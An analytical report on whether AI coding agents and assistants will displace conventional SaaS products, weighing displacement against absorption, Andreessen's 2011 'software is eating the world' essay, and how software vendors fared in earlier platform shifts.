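# Will AI displace conventional software products? The arguments, the "software is eating the world" precedent and the evidence

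## What is being claimed, and what counts as displacement

A conventional software product is a program with fixed functions that a vendor builds once and sells to many customers. Companies use such products for accounting, payroll, stock planning and sales follow-up. Generative AI, the technology behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write working programs on request and do some office work directly. Some investors, founders and AI companies therefore expect businesses to stop buying much of the software they now pay for. Others expect the existing software companies to build AI into their products and keep their customers. People on both sides use "replace" to describe different events, and distinguishing these requires some knowledge of what software customers pay for.

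### What a software customer pays for

A large program is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to copy. In *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, a survey from just after the dot-com crash, the economist Hal Varian pointed out that textbooks often assume a constant fixed cost and a marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) of zero, which is rarely true of physical products but normally true of information goods. If a program costs F to write and c to deliver to each customer, the average cost per customer with n customers is F/n + c. When c is tiny, doubling the number of customers nearly halves the average. A vendor with ten thousand customers can therefore spend far more on a program than any one of them could, and still charge each a small fraction of the total.

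The usual way to sell business software today is software as a service (SaaS), in which the vendor runs the program on its own servers and customers pay a subscription to use it over the internet. According to Forrester's *SaaS As We Know It Is Dead*, a guide for software buyers from early 2026, worldwide spending on SaaS was about $318 billion in 2025.

Salesforce (2026), an American company that sells databases of customers and deals, reported revenue of $41.5 billion in its annual report for the year to January, 95 percent of it from subscriptions and support. Many customers use one running copy of the application, each kept separate from the others, so they share the cost of delivery. Running the service and supporting its users took 16 percent of revenue. Research and development, which AI most obviously makes cheaper, took 15 percent, and sales and marketing took 35 percent.

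A company with 50 salespeople needs to track which firms they are selling to, whom they spoke to last, and how close each deal is to signing. In September 2026, Salesforce's *Sales Pricing* page offered paid editions of a database for this purpose at $25 to $550 per user per month. Salesforce charges by the seat, which is the right of one named person to use the product. At $100 per seat per month, the company pays $60,000 a year. A plan with round-the-clock support for serious failures adds 30 percent to the licence fees, or $18,000. The cheapest paid edition stores the contacts and deals. More expensive ones add price quotes and sales forecasts, and those above them add stronger security, backups and AI agents.

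Behind this product's screens is a database. Once the whole team enters its deals there, the database becomes a system of record, the software that holds a company's authoritative data on, for example, its accounts, staff or customers. Leaving such a system is expensive. Varian cites one study in which installing an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, a suite that runs a company's core operations, cost eleven times the price of the software in total, because of new infrastructure, consultants and retraining. That figure is more than twenty years old and describes an unusually demanding kind of software, so a sales database should cost proportionally less to move. But Salesforce warns investors that prospective customers may be unwilling to switch to it because they have put so much money and staff time into their existing systems.

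Salesforce's contracts typically run for 12 to 36 months, and the company generally invoices a year in advance. When a contract ends, the customer can renew, renew with fewer seats, or leave. Salesforce puts its attrition, meaning the contract value it loses to departures and reductions over twelve months, at about 8 percent. Most of any year's revenue therefore comes from the previous year's customers, and a customer who has found something better can act on it at renewal.

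### Four routes to displacement

Displacement means that customers stop buying a product, or never buy it, because AI provides what the product did. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, for example to run code or operate other programs. A coding agent is an AI agent that plans, writes, runs and corrects software. These agents could lead the company with 50 salespeople to pay its vendor less in four ways.

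A company that subscribes to a sales database could build its own. An employee describes to a coding agent how the team sells, the agent writes the program, and the company lets its subscription lapse. Bill Vass, chief technology officer of the consulting firm Booz Allen, expects this to cut out vendors, because agents can "just read your business policies and generate the software" (Tech Brew, *Is it really the end of SaaS as we know it?*, 2026). He sees this as a partial return to the time before the 1990s, when most businesses ran on custom-built programs. The company no longer needs the vendor, but it still uses software, which it now has to maintain itself.

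A general AI assistant could do the task directly. A sales manager who wants a forecast could ask the assistant, which would read the team's emails and notes and produce one without a forecasting program. ITPro's *AI is making us able to develop software* reports that investors worried about this route pointed to Anthropic's Cowork, an assistant with plug-ins for marketing, sales and data analysis. Because the assistant still needs a source of facts, it can replace the tools around a system of record more easily than the system itself.

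A company could also move to a new vendor whose product has AI at its core. Salesforce lists such firms among its competitors and writes that their products "may bypass traditional business process workflows or displace established user interfaces". A start-up might also use coding agents to copy the features of a complicated older product, which Forrester lists among investors' fears. In either case the incumbent, the vendor already established when the new technology arrived, loses a customer. The software industry as a whole may lose nothing, since the customer still pays a subscription to another vendor.

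In the last route, the customer keeps the product but buys fewer seats. Suppose agents take over routine follow-up messages and the company keeps 30 of its 50 salespeople. At $100 a seat per month, its annual bill drops from $60,000 to $36,000. *AI Is Eating SaaS Alive* (Urwin, 2026) describes this as the way leaner teams undermine per-seat pricing. Even an excellent product is exposed, because its revenue depends on how many people the customer employs. Salesforce also warns in its filings that AI may "transform workforce needs" and reduce demand. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, so the warning shows little more than that Salesforce's lawyers find the route plausible.

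### Absorption, and who expects what

The rival expectation is absorption, in which existing vendors add AI to their products and keep their customers and revenue. At Salesforce's list prices, this could work even if a customer's sales team shrinks. If the company cuts its team to 30 people and moves them to the $195 edition, which has built-in AI, it pays 30 × $195 × 12, or $70,200 a year, which is more than the 50 seats cost before. A vendor can also stop charging by the seat. Faisal Masud, who runs a services division at HP, told Tech Brew that HP was considering outcome pricing, which means charging for each completed result rather than each user.

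Bryan Goode (2026), in *Microsoft VP*, argues for absorption from inside a large vendor. Goode accepts that people will spend less time clicking through applications, but argues that applications will supply agents with data, permissions and business rules. According to ITPro, Matt Garman, who heads Amazon's cloud computing business, has said that today's larger SaaS providers have "an inside track to winning that business", but that those that do not change will lose it. Tamar Yehoshua of Atlassian, which sells project-management software, said that "SaaS is not going away". All three work for companies that benefit if they are right, and they say little about what absorption would cost vendors. Dmitry Rumbeshta, a start-up founder whom Urwin interviewed, pointed out that a vendor that adds agents immediately faces higher direct costs, because every task an agent performs uses computing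 power. The vendor could therefore make less profit even if it kept all its customers and revenue.

The displacement figure that news outlets repeated most readily came from Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral. He was speaking to CNBC in February 2026, at an event beside the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, according to OODA Loop's *More than 50% of enterprise software could switch to AI*. He said that "more than half of what's currently being bought by IT" in the form of SaaS "is going to shift to AI". His reason, also quoted by ITPro, was that Mistral and its customers can build a custom application for purchasing or supply-chain work in "a couple of days", where five years earlier the customer might have needed a specialised SaaS product.

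Mensch attached conditions that the headlines mostly dropped. Customers need the "right infrastructure" to connect their internal data to AI systems, and systems of record are "not going to change". So his estimate covers the programs people use to work on a company's data, not the software that holds the data. In the quoted remarks, he gives no date and doesn't say whether he meant half of the products or half of the money. The estimate is best read as an informed guess by someone with a commercial interest in the change. In TechRadar's *AI is making us able to develop software*, he calls it "a big opportunity for us" and mentions more than 100 business customers who have come to Mistral thinking of rebuilding their systems.

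Tatyana Mamut, a former Salesforce vice president who now runs a start-up that monitors AI agents, expects the SaaS market to shrink greatly within about five years. She told Tech Brew that AI will remove the main obstacles to switching software, because agents need no retraining and language models can work with disorganised data. If that is right, even systems of record lose much of their protection. Vass expects agents to cut out many vendors, but he also expects many others to succeed in selling agents themselves. In March 2026 he had not yet seen a company cancel a SaaS contract in favour of its own agent system.

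Others fall between the two camps and think the answer depends on the type of product. Forrester expects trouble for vendors of tools that do one job for companies in any industry, especially where customers can leave cheaply. It expects software for a particular complex field, such as hospital records, to do better, along with vendors that have data nobody else has. It places the big suites from companies such as Oracle and Salesforce somewhere in the middle. Customers may keep these suites but do their work through a layer of agents owned by another company. Masud likewise thinks the effect will vary by product, with small specialised tools more exposed than large integrated platforms, and expects lower prices to be the main effect. People who hold this view disagree about which products are safe. Forrester thinks specialised software is comparatively safe, while Mensch says his customers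 can now build it in days. Part of the difference is terminology, since Mensch was talking about departments such as purchasing and Forrester mostly about whole industries. The rest is a disagreement about how much of a specialised product's value lies in code that an agent could write.

### Share price, revenue and the end of a product

A fall in a vendor's share price, a fall in its revenue and the end of its product can each happen without the others. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating them as stages of the same event.

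A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years, and it can change in an afternoon. By mid-February 2026, a fund of software shares with Salesforce among its largest holdings had lost more than 20 percent since the start of the year. Yet Salesforce (2026) reported revenue of $11.3 billion for the quarter to July, 11 percent more than a year earlier. About $456 million of that came from Informatica, which Salesforce had bought since the year-earlier quarter. Without Informatica, revenue would have grown about 6.5 percent.

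This growth does not prove the investors wrong, because subscription revenue lags behind customers' decisions. At the end of January 2026, Salesforce had signed contracts due to bring in about $35.1 billion over the next twelve months, or about 85 percent of its revenue for the previous year. Even if every customer had decided that day never to sign another contract, the next annual report would still have looked fairly healthy. A fall in revenue may also have a cause other than AI. Salesforce's revenue from consulting and similar services fell 4 percent in the year to January, which the company attributes to weaker demand for large multi-year projects.

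A product ends when its vendor stops selling it or its last customers leave. Revenue can fall long before then, or without the product ending at all. A vendor that halves its price to hold off an AI rival, for example, loses revenue but keeps its customers. A vendor can also retire a product, move its users to a more expensive suite and report growth. A cut in seats is partial displacement, but it becomes absorption if the vendor earns the money back by selling agents to the same customer. The hardest losses to detect are sales that never happen. A new company that has a coding agent write its sales database in its first week will not appear in any vendor's attrition figures.

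No single kind of evidence covers all of this, so the report uses several. It starts with the historical record, including Marc Andreessen's 2011 essay "Why Software Is Eating the World", which both sides appeal to, and how software companies fared when earlier changes in computing overtook them. It then covers economic theory on when a company should build what it could buy, and on what happens to competition and prices when code becomes cheap. Next, it looks at tests of coding agents and data on how much of their output people go on to use, which bear on whether the substitutes work. The last sections cover share prices, what buyers and vendors report about actual purchases, and individual companies that replaced a product or whose product survived.

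## What the 2011 essay predicted, and what happened

Marc Andreessen co-founded Netscape, which made one of the first popular web browsers, and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In August 2011 he published an essay in the Wall Street Journal arguing that software companies were about to take over large parts of the economy. Most of his predictions concern how software would affect other industries. Only one sentence deals with established software companies, and it has proved less accurate than much of the rest.

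### The argument of 2011

In *Why Software Is Eating the World*, Andreessen (2011) answered investors who feared a second dot-com bubble. Apple's shares cost about 15 times its yearly earnings, roughly the same multiple as the overall market, despite its enormous profits. He thought investors were too preoccupied with share prices and wanted people to look at what the new companies could do.

Andreessen began by arguing that, after sixty years of computers and twenty of the modern internet, the technology needed to transform industries through software finally worked and could be delivered worldwide. Over two billion people used broadband, up from perhaps 50 million a decade earlier, and he expected at least five billion to own smartphones within ten years.

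Running an internet application had also become much cheaper. In 2000 his business partner, Ben Horowitz, ran an early cloud computing company called Loudcloud, where a customer paid about $150,000 a month to run a basic application. By 2011 the same application cost about $1,500 a month on Amazon's cloud, an average fall of about 34 percent a year. Lower costs and better programming tools let a start-up enter an industry without first building its own infrastructure.

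Andreessen concluded from the low cost of entry and the huge market that software would disrupt many more industries over the next ten years, with new Silicon Valley companies responsible "in more cases than not". This conclusion also requires established companies to be unwilling or unable to use cheap computing, which is available to them too. Andreessen supported that premise mainly with examples. One was Borders, an American chain of bookshops, which handed its online business to Amazon in 2001 because it thought internet sales were unimportant, and was closing its last shops by the time he wrote.

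Andreessen used the term "software company" broadly. He counted Amazon, which sold books, and Netflix, which rented out films, because he considered software their core strength. He also included older companies that had used software to get ahead, such as Walmart and FedEx. In industries with a heavy physical component, such as oil and gas, he expected software to be mainly an opportunity for incumbents. People who quote the essay's title usually leave out this exception, though it covers a lot of the economy.

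Andreessen disclosed that his firm had invested in Facebook, Groupon, Skype, Twitter, Zynga and Foursquare, and that he had personally invested in LinkedIn. These investments don't make his argument wrong, but they probably influenced his choice of examples. He named Skype, Zynga and LinkedIn as the fastest-growing companies in telecoms, video games and recruiting.

### What became of the companies and industries he named

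Amazon and Netflix did roughly what Andreessen expected. Amazon reported sales of $34 billion for 2010 and $638 billion for 2024. Netflix had about 25 million subscribers in mid-2011 and more than 300 million at the end of 2024. LinkedIn also prospered, though Microsoft bought it in 2016. According to GeekWire, LinkedIn's revenue reached $19.8 billion in the year to June 2026. Andreessen had written that LinkedIn had the chance to eat a $400 billion recruiting industry, and its revenue from all sources is about 5 percent of that.

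The other three companies did less well. Andreessen credited Groupon, which sells discount vouchers, with over $700 million of revenue in 2010. A month after the essay, Groupon cut that figure to $313 million because it had counted money it passed on to merchants. Its revenue in 2024 was about $493 million. Andreessen described Zynga, the maker of FarmVille, as overtaking the traditional games publishers, but one of them, Take-Two, bought it in 2022. Microsoft bought Skype in 2011 and closed it in May 2025.

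Lichtenberg (2026), in *Marc Andreessen made a dire software prediction 15 years ago*, nevertheless lists Skype and telecoms among the predictions that came true. He has a point about the industry, since phone calls did largely move to software, but Skype did not end up winning that market. Forecasts about AI start-ups could likewise be right about an industry and wrong about which company will win it.

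Some of the expected losers also did well. Sinofsky (2026), in *Death of Software. Nah*, recalls a technology conference where the audience believed Walmart had no chance against Amazon. Both are now trillion-dollar retailers. In his account, the move to online shopping took about as long as a professional career, far longer than people predicted in 1995. Sinofsky works with Andreessen's firm, which invests in software, and has an interest in calming investors, but Walmart's survival is a matter of record.

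In 2011, Andreessen named health care and education as the next industries that software would transform, and his firm was backing start-ups in both. In 2016, according to Trusted Insight, he thought start-ups were only beginning to tackle them and admitted that the hope might be "pure hubris". By March 2023, when Fortune (2023) reported on his newsletter, he was calling both sectors "technologically stagnant" and blaming regulation, licensing and cartels (pmarca, *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*). Regulation may explain part of the failure, but both industries were already heavily regulated when he made the forecast.

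Software has since entered health care mostly as something that hospitals buy, and patients in England still go to the NHS for care. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) told investors that NHS England was giving the Copilot assistant to 505,000 clinicians and staff.

### Oracle and Microsoft

Andreessen's claim about software incumbents is the most relevant to whether AI will displace today's vendors. He wrote that companies like Oracle and Microsoft were "increasingly threatened with irrelevance" by new products such as Salesforce and Android, Google's phone operating system.

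Neither Microsoft nor Oracle became irrelevant. Microsoft's revenue rose from $69.9 billion in its 2011 financial year to $331.8 billion in 2026, according to GeekWire. Oracle's rose from $35.6 billion to a record $67.4 billion. Salesforce grew much faster in percentage terms, from about $1.7 billion to $41.5 billion, but Microsoft added more than six times as much revenue. Both older companies rebuilt their main products for the cloud.

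Andreessen was more accurate about particular products. Android and Apple's iPhone took over the phone market, and Microsoft stopped trying to compete in it. GeekWire reports that revenue from Windows and Devices, once Microsoft's biggest source of growth, has been flat for four years at around $17 billion, or about 5 percent of the company's total. LinkedIn now brings in more. Microsoft's growth comes from servers and cloud services ($129.4 billion) and from business subscriptions to Microsoft 365 ($102 billion), which includes Office. Salesforce has over four times the revenue of Dynamics, Microsoft's competing line of business applications, although both totals include more than sales databases.

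Oracle has done less well, with revenue growing a little over 4 percent a year between 2011 and 2026, not adjusted for inflation. Much of its recent growth comes from renting out computing infrastructure, which is a different business from selling software. Oracle (2026) reported that total revenue rose 30 percent to $19.3 billion in the quarter to August 2026. Infrastructure revenue rose 121 percent to $7.4 billion, and that rise accounts for about nine-tenths of the total increase. Revenue from cloud applications, which compete with Salesforce, grew 10 percent. In the previous quarter, Oracle had reported that revenue from its older software fell 2 percent as customers moved to the cloud.

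A software company can therefore survive the decline of the product that made it rich, either by changing how it sells its software or by selling something else. The difference matters for a forecast about software products, because Oracle's total revenue would look healthy even if its applications were losing customers.

The threat may also have been real in 2011, and Microsoft and Oracle may have changed because of it. Revenue figures are not enough to tell whether that happened. By February 2026, Salesforce, the challenger in 2011, had become an incumbent. Lichtenberg reports that Morgan Stanley's software analysts named Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow as the companies best placed to benefit from AI.

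### Did software eat the world?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks the essay's prediction mostly did not come true. In *Why I'm not worried about AI causing mass unemployment*, Lee (2023) compiled a list of successful internet start-ups founded since 2009, with help from the head of a job-search site, and looked at which industries they had changed. He found that Instagram, Slack and TikTok had entered fields that technology companies already dominated, while Stripe and Robinhood had put modern interfaces on traditional financial services. Cryptocurrency companies hoped to make banks irrelevant, but were still far from mainstream use.

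The companies that best fit Andreessen's thesis used software to sell physical services, and most of them had struggled. WeWork had failed to disrupt commercial property, and shares in the scooter company Bird had lost 97 percent of their value in under two years. Lee expected Uber and Airbnb to last, but he saw Uber as a marginal improvement on taxis and noted that Airbnb had only a modest share of the lodging industry. People still mostly went to the same schools and hospitals as they had 10 or 20 years before. Lee attributed these outcomes to Silicon Valley's tendency to overestimate information technology and underestimate the complexity of the physical world.

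Lee also pointed out that American GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, rose more between 1962 and 1992 than between 1992 and 2022. This adds little, since many things besides software affect growth and nobody knows how much growth there would have been in the later period without it. The list of start-ups is better evidence because it tests Andreessen's forecast that new companies would do most of the disrupting, and the forecast does badly. But the list doesn't show what Walmart or a bank did with its own software.

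Andreessen defended his thesis a few months later, though not in reply to Lee. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, Ben Thompson suggested that Amazon had increasingly become a logistics company, whose advantage lay in physical assets that cost billions to build. Andreessen answered that car makers had dismissed Tesla with much the same argument. He stood by what he called the strong form of his claim, that "in the long run, the best software companies win". He noted that Tesla was worth more than the rest of the car industry combined, but conceded that the rest sold far more cars.

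A market value is a forecast, so it is weak evidence that another forecast was right. The essay's claim is also hard to test, because if Amazon wins because of its warehouses and still counts as the best software company, it is hard to imagine a winner that would contradict the claim.

A commenter on Lee's article at Understanding AI argued, more convincingly, that software had eaten the world "mostly from within". Shops connect their tills to stock systems and plumbers use dispatch software, but technology companies have not replaced the shops or the plumbers. This view is consistent with Lee's facts and with Andreessen's examples of Walmart, FedEx and the oil companies, and it still gives software a large role. But it conflicts with Andreessen's picture of start-ups invading industry after industry "with impunity". The economist Brad DeLong reached a similar position when he recommended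 Lee's article three years later, writing that software had eaten a large slice of the world but not all of it.

Software vendors benefited most when industries changed from within, because retailers, hospitals and plumbers all needed programs, and many bought subscriptions. AI could now reduce that spending.

### How the phrase turned on software

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips used for most AI. In May 2017 he said, in MIT Technology Review's *Nvidia CEO* (2017), "Software is eating the world, but AI is going to eat software." An interviewer had asked whether the uses of machine learning could keep growing so quickly, and Huang had first replied that very little of the code in the world's businesses used AI yet and that many companies were trying to catch up.

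Huang was speaking more than five years before ChatGPT, and he went on to talk about cars and medical diagnosis. In context, he seems to have meant that programs trained on data would replace programs whose rules people write by hand. That would change how companies make software, but it wouldn't mean that customers would stop buying it. In the same week, GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO* quoted him telling investors that AI would "infuse all of software", which is closer to saying that AI would become part of software than that it would displace it. He came closer to describing coding agents in January 2018, when he told Fortune (2018) that his chips would power software that writes software.

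After software shares began to fall in early 2026, TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* presented his 2017 line as a prophecy of the "impending death of software". Huang disagrees with people who cite the line as support for displacement. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Nvidia CEO Pushes Back Fear of AI Replacing Software Tools* reports that at a conference in February 2026 he called the notion that AI would replace software tools "the most illogical thing in the world". He is not a neutral source, because Nvidia sells chips for AI and benefits if software companies keep adding AI to their products.

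A month later, Immerman and Rodriguez (2026), two investors at Andreessen's firm, took up the phrase in *Good news*, arguing that AI will eat application software and that the industry will be bigger as a result. They expect trouble for simple tools that only present data more conveniently, and for old systems of record whose owners raise prices every year. They also concede that AI will make it easier to leave a vendor. They mostly predict that new companies will take the lead in a growing industry, and their firm makes its money by investing in such companies.

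Lichtenberg applies the metaphor to seat cuts, in which software eats into its makers' revenue by taking over its users' jobs.

### How far the analogy goes

By 2011, it had become cheap to run a program and reach customers. Now it is becoming cheap to write one, which affects competition differently. In the simple model, a vendor with n customers has a cost per customer of F/n + c. Cheap hosting mainly reduced c, the cost of serving each customer, and helped companies that could spread one program over millions of users. Coding agents reduce F, the cost of writing the program, so a program can pay for itself with far fewer customers, perhaps only one. The computing costs of AI features can also push c back up. The success of Amazon and Netflix, which won by becoming enormous, is therefore weak evidence of whether small vendors or in-house programs will do well.

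Cheap code may also matter less than cheap hosting did. Immerman and Rodriguez argue that code was never the source of a software company's value, because otherwise free open-source programs or low-paid programmers abroad would have ruined the big vendors years ago. This is a strong argument against the idea that a start-up can put Salesforce out of business by copying its features, but a weaker one against the idea that customers will build their own software. Companies that adapted open-source software or hired programmers abroad still needed people who could manage the work, whereas an office employee can instruct a coding agent in ordinary language.

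Like software vendors, the companies that lost most in the earlier period dealt in information. Borders, Blockbuster and Kodak depended on selling physical carriers for words, films and pictures, and lost their business when that content went online. Hospitals and oil companies sold things that software could not deliver. A conventional software product consists entirely of information, so the physical complexity that Lee emphasised does not protect it. Regulation, which Andreessen blamed for the stagnation of health care, protects it only where the vendor serves a regulated industry. Andreessen's newsletter contrasted such industries with less regulated ones, where technology pushes prices down every year, and Fortune gives computer software as an example of the less regulated kind.

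Lee's scepticism about the 2011 essay therefore gives software vendors little reason for reassurance. He expected AI's impact to be concentrated in "information-focused industries and occupations". He also guessed that most companies would use programmers' higher productivity to produce more software, but vendors benefit from this only if their customers don't write the software themselves.

But software vendors have an advantage that Borders lacked. Borders did not understand online selling and gave the job to a competitor. Software companies already employ programmers, who can use coding agents as soon as anyone else can. Microsoft owns GitHub, where many programmers store and review code, and it told investors in July 2026 that an agent was involved in one in three pull requests (proposed code changes) there. Andreessen's argument depended on incumbents that could not or would not use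 the new technology, which is much harder to assume of software companies.

AI companies also have a different relationship with the industry they might displace, because they both supply established software companies and compete with them. Amazon sold bookselling software to Borders only briefly, and mostly competed with it for book buyers. Netflix and Skype also competed for the final customer, while LinkedIn earned money by selling tools to recruiters. Today, Microsoft's customers can use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral through its cloud, but Anthropic also offers its own office assistant, and Mistral helps businesses build replacements for their SaaS products. If AI companies move on to selling finished work, such as resolved customer queries, they will compete with software vendors even more directly.

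A software vendor whose AI supplier is also a rival is in roughly the position Borders was in with Amazon after 2001. But Borders had a single partner running its online shop, while a software vendor can often choose between several AI models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that in the company's new system "every model is substitutable". A vendor that can switch models can make its suppliers compete for its business, so it is in less danger than one whose product works well with only one model.

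The precedent offers the least evidence about the vendors most at risk. Andreessen named two software incumbents, both among the richest companies in the industry, with the money to rebuild their products and buy others. He did not discuss any medium-sized vendor that depended on a single product. Even Sinofsky, who thinks talk of the death of software is nonsense, lists Sun, Lotus and EMC among the companies that did not survive earlier changes in computing.

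## How software companies fared in earlier platform shifts

Microsoft and Oracle, the two incumbents that Andreessen expected to fade, had both grown large during earlier platform shifts, which are changes in the computing systems on which companies build and sell software. There have been four major shifts since the late 1980s: from the DOS operating system to Windows, from mainframes to networks of smaller computers, from installed software to the cloud, and from desktop computers to phones. Each ruined some leading vendors and enriched others, and people arguing about AI tend to cite the cases that support their view.

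### From DOS to Windows

In the 1980s most personal computers ran DOS, which people used mainly by typing commands. Its leading word processor was WordPerfect, and its leading spreadsheet was Lotus 1-2-3. Microsoft's Windows replaced typed commands with a mouse, menus and icons, and it caught on with version 3.0, released in May 1990. Microsoft also made a word processor, Word, and a spreadsheet, Excel.

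The market shares below come from several sources. Low End Mac's *The Rise of the Microsoft Monopoly* (2008) took the spreadsheet shares for 1988 and 1995 from the economist Stan Liebowitz's data on units sold. Gandal, Markovich and Riordan's *Ain't it "suite"?* (2018) gives shares of revenue for 1991. The US Department of Justice's *Microsoft At A Glance* lists the shares of Microsoft's rivals in 1993, and the Microsoft figures for that year are what is left after subtracting those shares. Novell, a former owner of WordPerfect, gave eWeek the word-processing shares for 1996 when it sued Microsoft.

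| Year | WordPerfect | Word | Lotus 1-2-3 | Excel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | – | – | nearly 70% | about 10% |
| 1991 | 48% | 23% | 66% | 19% |
| 1993 | 36% | about 48% | 37% | about 54% |
| 1995–96 | under 10% | about 90% | – | about 70% |

WordPerfect was late to Windows, partly by choice. According to testimony in *Novell, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp* (US District Court for the District of Utah, 2012), Pete Peterson, one of the company's principals, refused to work on anything that would put "another penny in Bill Gates' pocket". In a September 1990 news article, *Windows Tips Software Firms' Power Balance*, Peterson admitted that Windows was taking away growth, but thought a good Windows product could win back the lost share. The company released a Windows version in November 1991, eighteen months after Windows 3.0, and it sold poorly. By 1992, Word for Windows was the best-selling word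 processor, according to Bergin's *Word Processing Timeline* (2006).

Lotus tried harder to adapt and still failed. Liebowitz and Margolis's *Major Markets* describes how Lotus bet on OS/2, a rival operating system, kept several DOS versions going at once, and then offered Windows users essentially a translation of a DOS program. Its spreadsheet, 1-2-3, won one magazine comparison in ten years. Microsoft had learned to write graphical programs on Apple's Macintosh, a market Lotus had largely ignored. Liebowitz and Margolis are sympathetic to Microsoft, and their publisher took donations from the company, but anyone can check the magazine reviews. Betting on OS/2 was less foolish than it looks now, since some Microsoft executives were urging developers to write for it.

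Excel still took about five years to overtake 1-2-3. *Major Markets* suggests that users expected Lotus to catch up with its next upgrade and changed their minds only after two disappointing versions. Many businesses had also written macros, small programs inside their spreadsheets, that they did not want to lose.

Novell blamed WordPerfect's decline on Microsoft's control of Windows. *Novell Sues Microsoft over WordPerfect* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2004) reports that Novell bought WordPerfect and a spreadsheet, Quattro Pro, in 1994, when the two were worth more than $1 billion. It sold them in 1996 for about $170 million. Novell's best evidence was an October 1994 email in which Gates decided to withhold some Windows 95 programming features from rivals until Microsoft could use them to give its own programs "a real advantage". Eleven of the twelve jurors would have found Microsoft liable,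 but the jury could not agree and the judge ruled for Microsoft. The Supreme Court let that result stand, according to *Court declines to hear Microsoft antitrust case* (2014). Word had overtaken WordPerfect before Gates wrote the email, however, so his decision cannot explain how WordPerfect lost its lead.

Quicken, Intuit's program for managing household money, survived the shift to Windows even though Microsoft, the platform's owner, competed with it directly. Intuit had a Windows version as early as Microsoft did. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Network Effects and the Microsoft Case*, put Quicken's share of the Windows market for such programs at 70 to 80 percent in the early 1990s, and Microsoft could not dislodge it even at a lower price. An older rival, Managing Your Money, had no Windows version until 1994 and lost most of its market, although its high price had hurt it before then.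 Quicken is only one example, so its survival doesn't prove that owning the platform was unimportant.

Stand-alone products also lost ground to bundles. Microsoft sold Word and Excel together in a suite, Office, for less than the two cost separately. Gandal and colleagues count 0.6 million suites sold in 1992 and 38.8 million in 1998, while sales of separate word processors fell from 4.7 million to 2.4 million. Dataquest estimated in *Worldwide Office Suite Market Grew 57 Percent in 1995* (1996) that Microsoft took 89 percent of suite revenue in 1995.

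Spending on office software grew in the 1990s even though prices fell sharply. The average price that vendors received for a spreadsheet fell by more than 80 percent between 1988 and 1997, to about $50. Revenue from office software rose from about $2.6 billion in 1991 to more than $6 billion in 1998, according to a preliminary version of the same study by Gandal, Markovich and Riordan (2002). The number of new copies of Windows sold each year went up eightfold between 1992 and 1998, which more than made up for the lower prices. Business software vendors today can't expect nearly as much growth in human users, so if AI pushes their prices down, they will need to charge for something else, such as work done by agents.

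### From mainframes to client-server

Large companies in the 1980s did their accounts on mainframes, big central computers made mostly by IBM. In the client-server design that followed, desktop computers handled the display and some of the processing, and got their data from shared machines called servers. In 1987, a typical mainframe program from Cullinet, a leading vendor, cost about $300,000, while most personal-computer programs cost less than $600, according to *The Free-For-All Has Begun*. In the same article, Microsoft's Bill Gates predicted that profit margins would suffer as the mainframe and personal-computer software businesses merged, but Microsoft's own margins did not suffer.

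Computer Associates, which collected ageing mainframe products, bought Cullinet in 1989, before it could make the change. The two biggest American sellers of mainframe accounting programs merged to form Dun & Bradstreet Software, which was slow to produce client-server versions, and a Canadian company bought it in 1996. SAP, a German vendor of mainframe programs for accounting and manufacturing, did much better. It rewrote its product for client-server as R/3, released in 1992, and its revenue rose from 831 million Deutschmarks that year to almost 8.5 billion in 1998. Oracle's database ran on many makes of computer, which suited companies mixing machines from different suppliers. The company's annual revenue rose from just under $1 billion in 1990 to about $10 billion in 2000.

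Customers typically paid for a licence up front and then a yearly maintenance fee. Many companies replaced old systems in the late 1990s for fear that they would fail when the year 2000 arrived, so some of the boom had nothing to do with the new design. In the American national accounts, business investment in software roughly tripled during the decade. That figure includes programs companies wrote for themselves, so it doesn't show how much of the growth went to vendors.

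### From installed software to the cloud

Siebel Systems dominated software for sales teams in 2000. Its customers bought licences, installed the program on their own servers and often hired consultants to adapt it. Salesforce, founded in 1999, ran its program on its own servers and charged about $50 per user per month, so a sales manager could start without a large budget or help from the IT department.

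Siebel's revenue then fell from about $2 billion in 2001 to $1.35 billion in 2003, and Oracle agreed to buy it in 2005. The dot-com crash, which cut technology spending everywhere, must have caused much of the decline. People often say Salesforce destroyed Siebel, but Salesforce's revenue was only $96 million in the year to January 2004, about a seventh of the annual revenue Siebel had lost. That figure understates Salesforce's effect, because a customer who subscribes pays far less in the first year than one who buys a licence. Even so, Salesforce didn't pass Siebel's peak revenue until its 2012 financial year.

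Adobe, which makes Photoshop and other design programs, switched to subscriptions before a rival forced it to. It began selling them in 2012 and announced in 2013 that it would stop releasing new versions under permanent licences. Revenue fell from $4.4 billion in its 2012 financial year to $4.1 billion in 2013 and barely moved in 2014. Annual profit fell from $833 million to $268 million over the same two years. Revenue then rose to $5.9 billion in 2016 and $21.5 billion in 2024. The programs still ran mostly on customers' own computers, so this was more a change in pricing than in technology. A vendor that moves from charging per user to charging for outcomes could face the same dip in revenue and profit.

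Microsoft moved Office to subscriptions more gradually. It launched Office 365 in 2011 but kept selling permanent licences, and its revenue did not dip as Adobe's did. The division that sold Office took in about $22 billion that year, while business subscriptions to Microsoft 365 brought in $102 billion in the 2026 financial year. The later figure covers more products, including security and some Windows licences, but the growth is far too large for those additions to explain all of it. Google had offered businesses a web-based alternative since 2007 for $50 per user per year, less than many companies paid for Office, but most large companies stayed with Microsoft.

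Gartner's estimates of worldwide spending on business software rose from roughly $280 billion in 2012 to more than $1 trillion in 2024, before inflation.

### From desktop to mobile

Phones changed both the device and the way people bought programs. Apple opened its App Store in 2008 and took a commission on sales, and most apps cost little or nothing. The platforms that earlier phones used soon disappeared. Symbian, the system on Nokia's phones, ran on more than 60 percent of smartphones sold in 2007, but Nokia gave up on it in 2011. Microsoft, which had sold phone software since before the iPhone, bought Nokia's phone business in 2014 and wrote off most of the price a year later.

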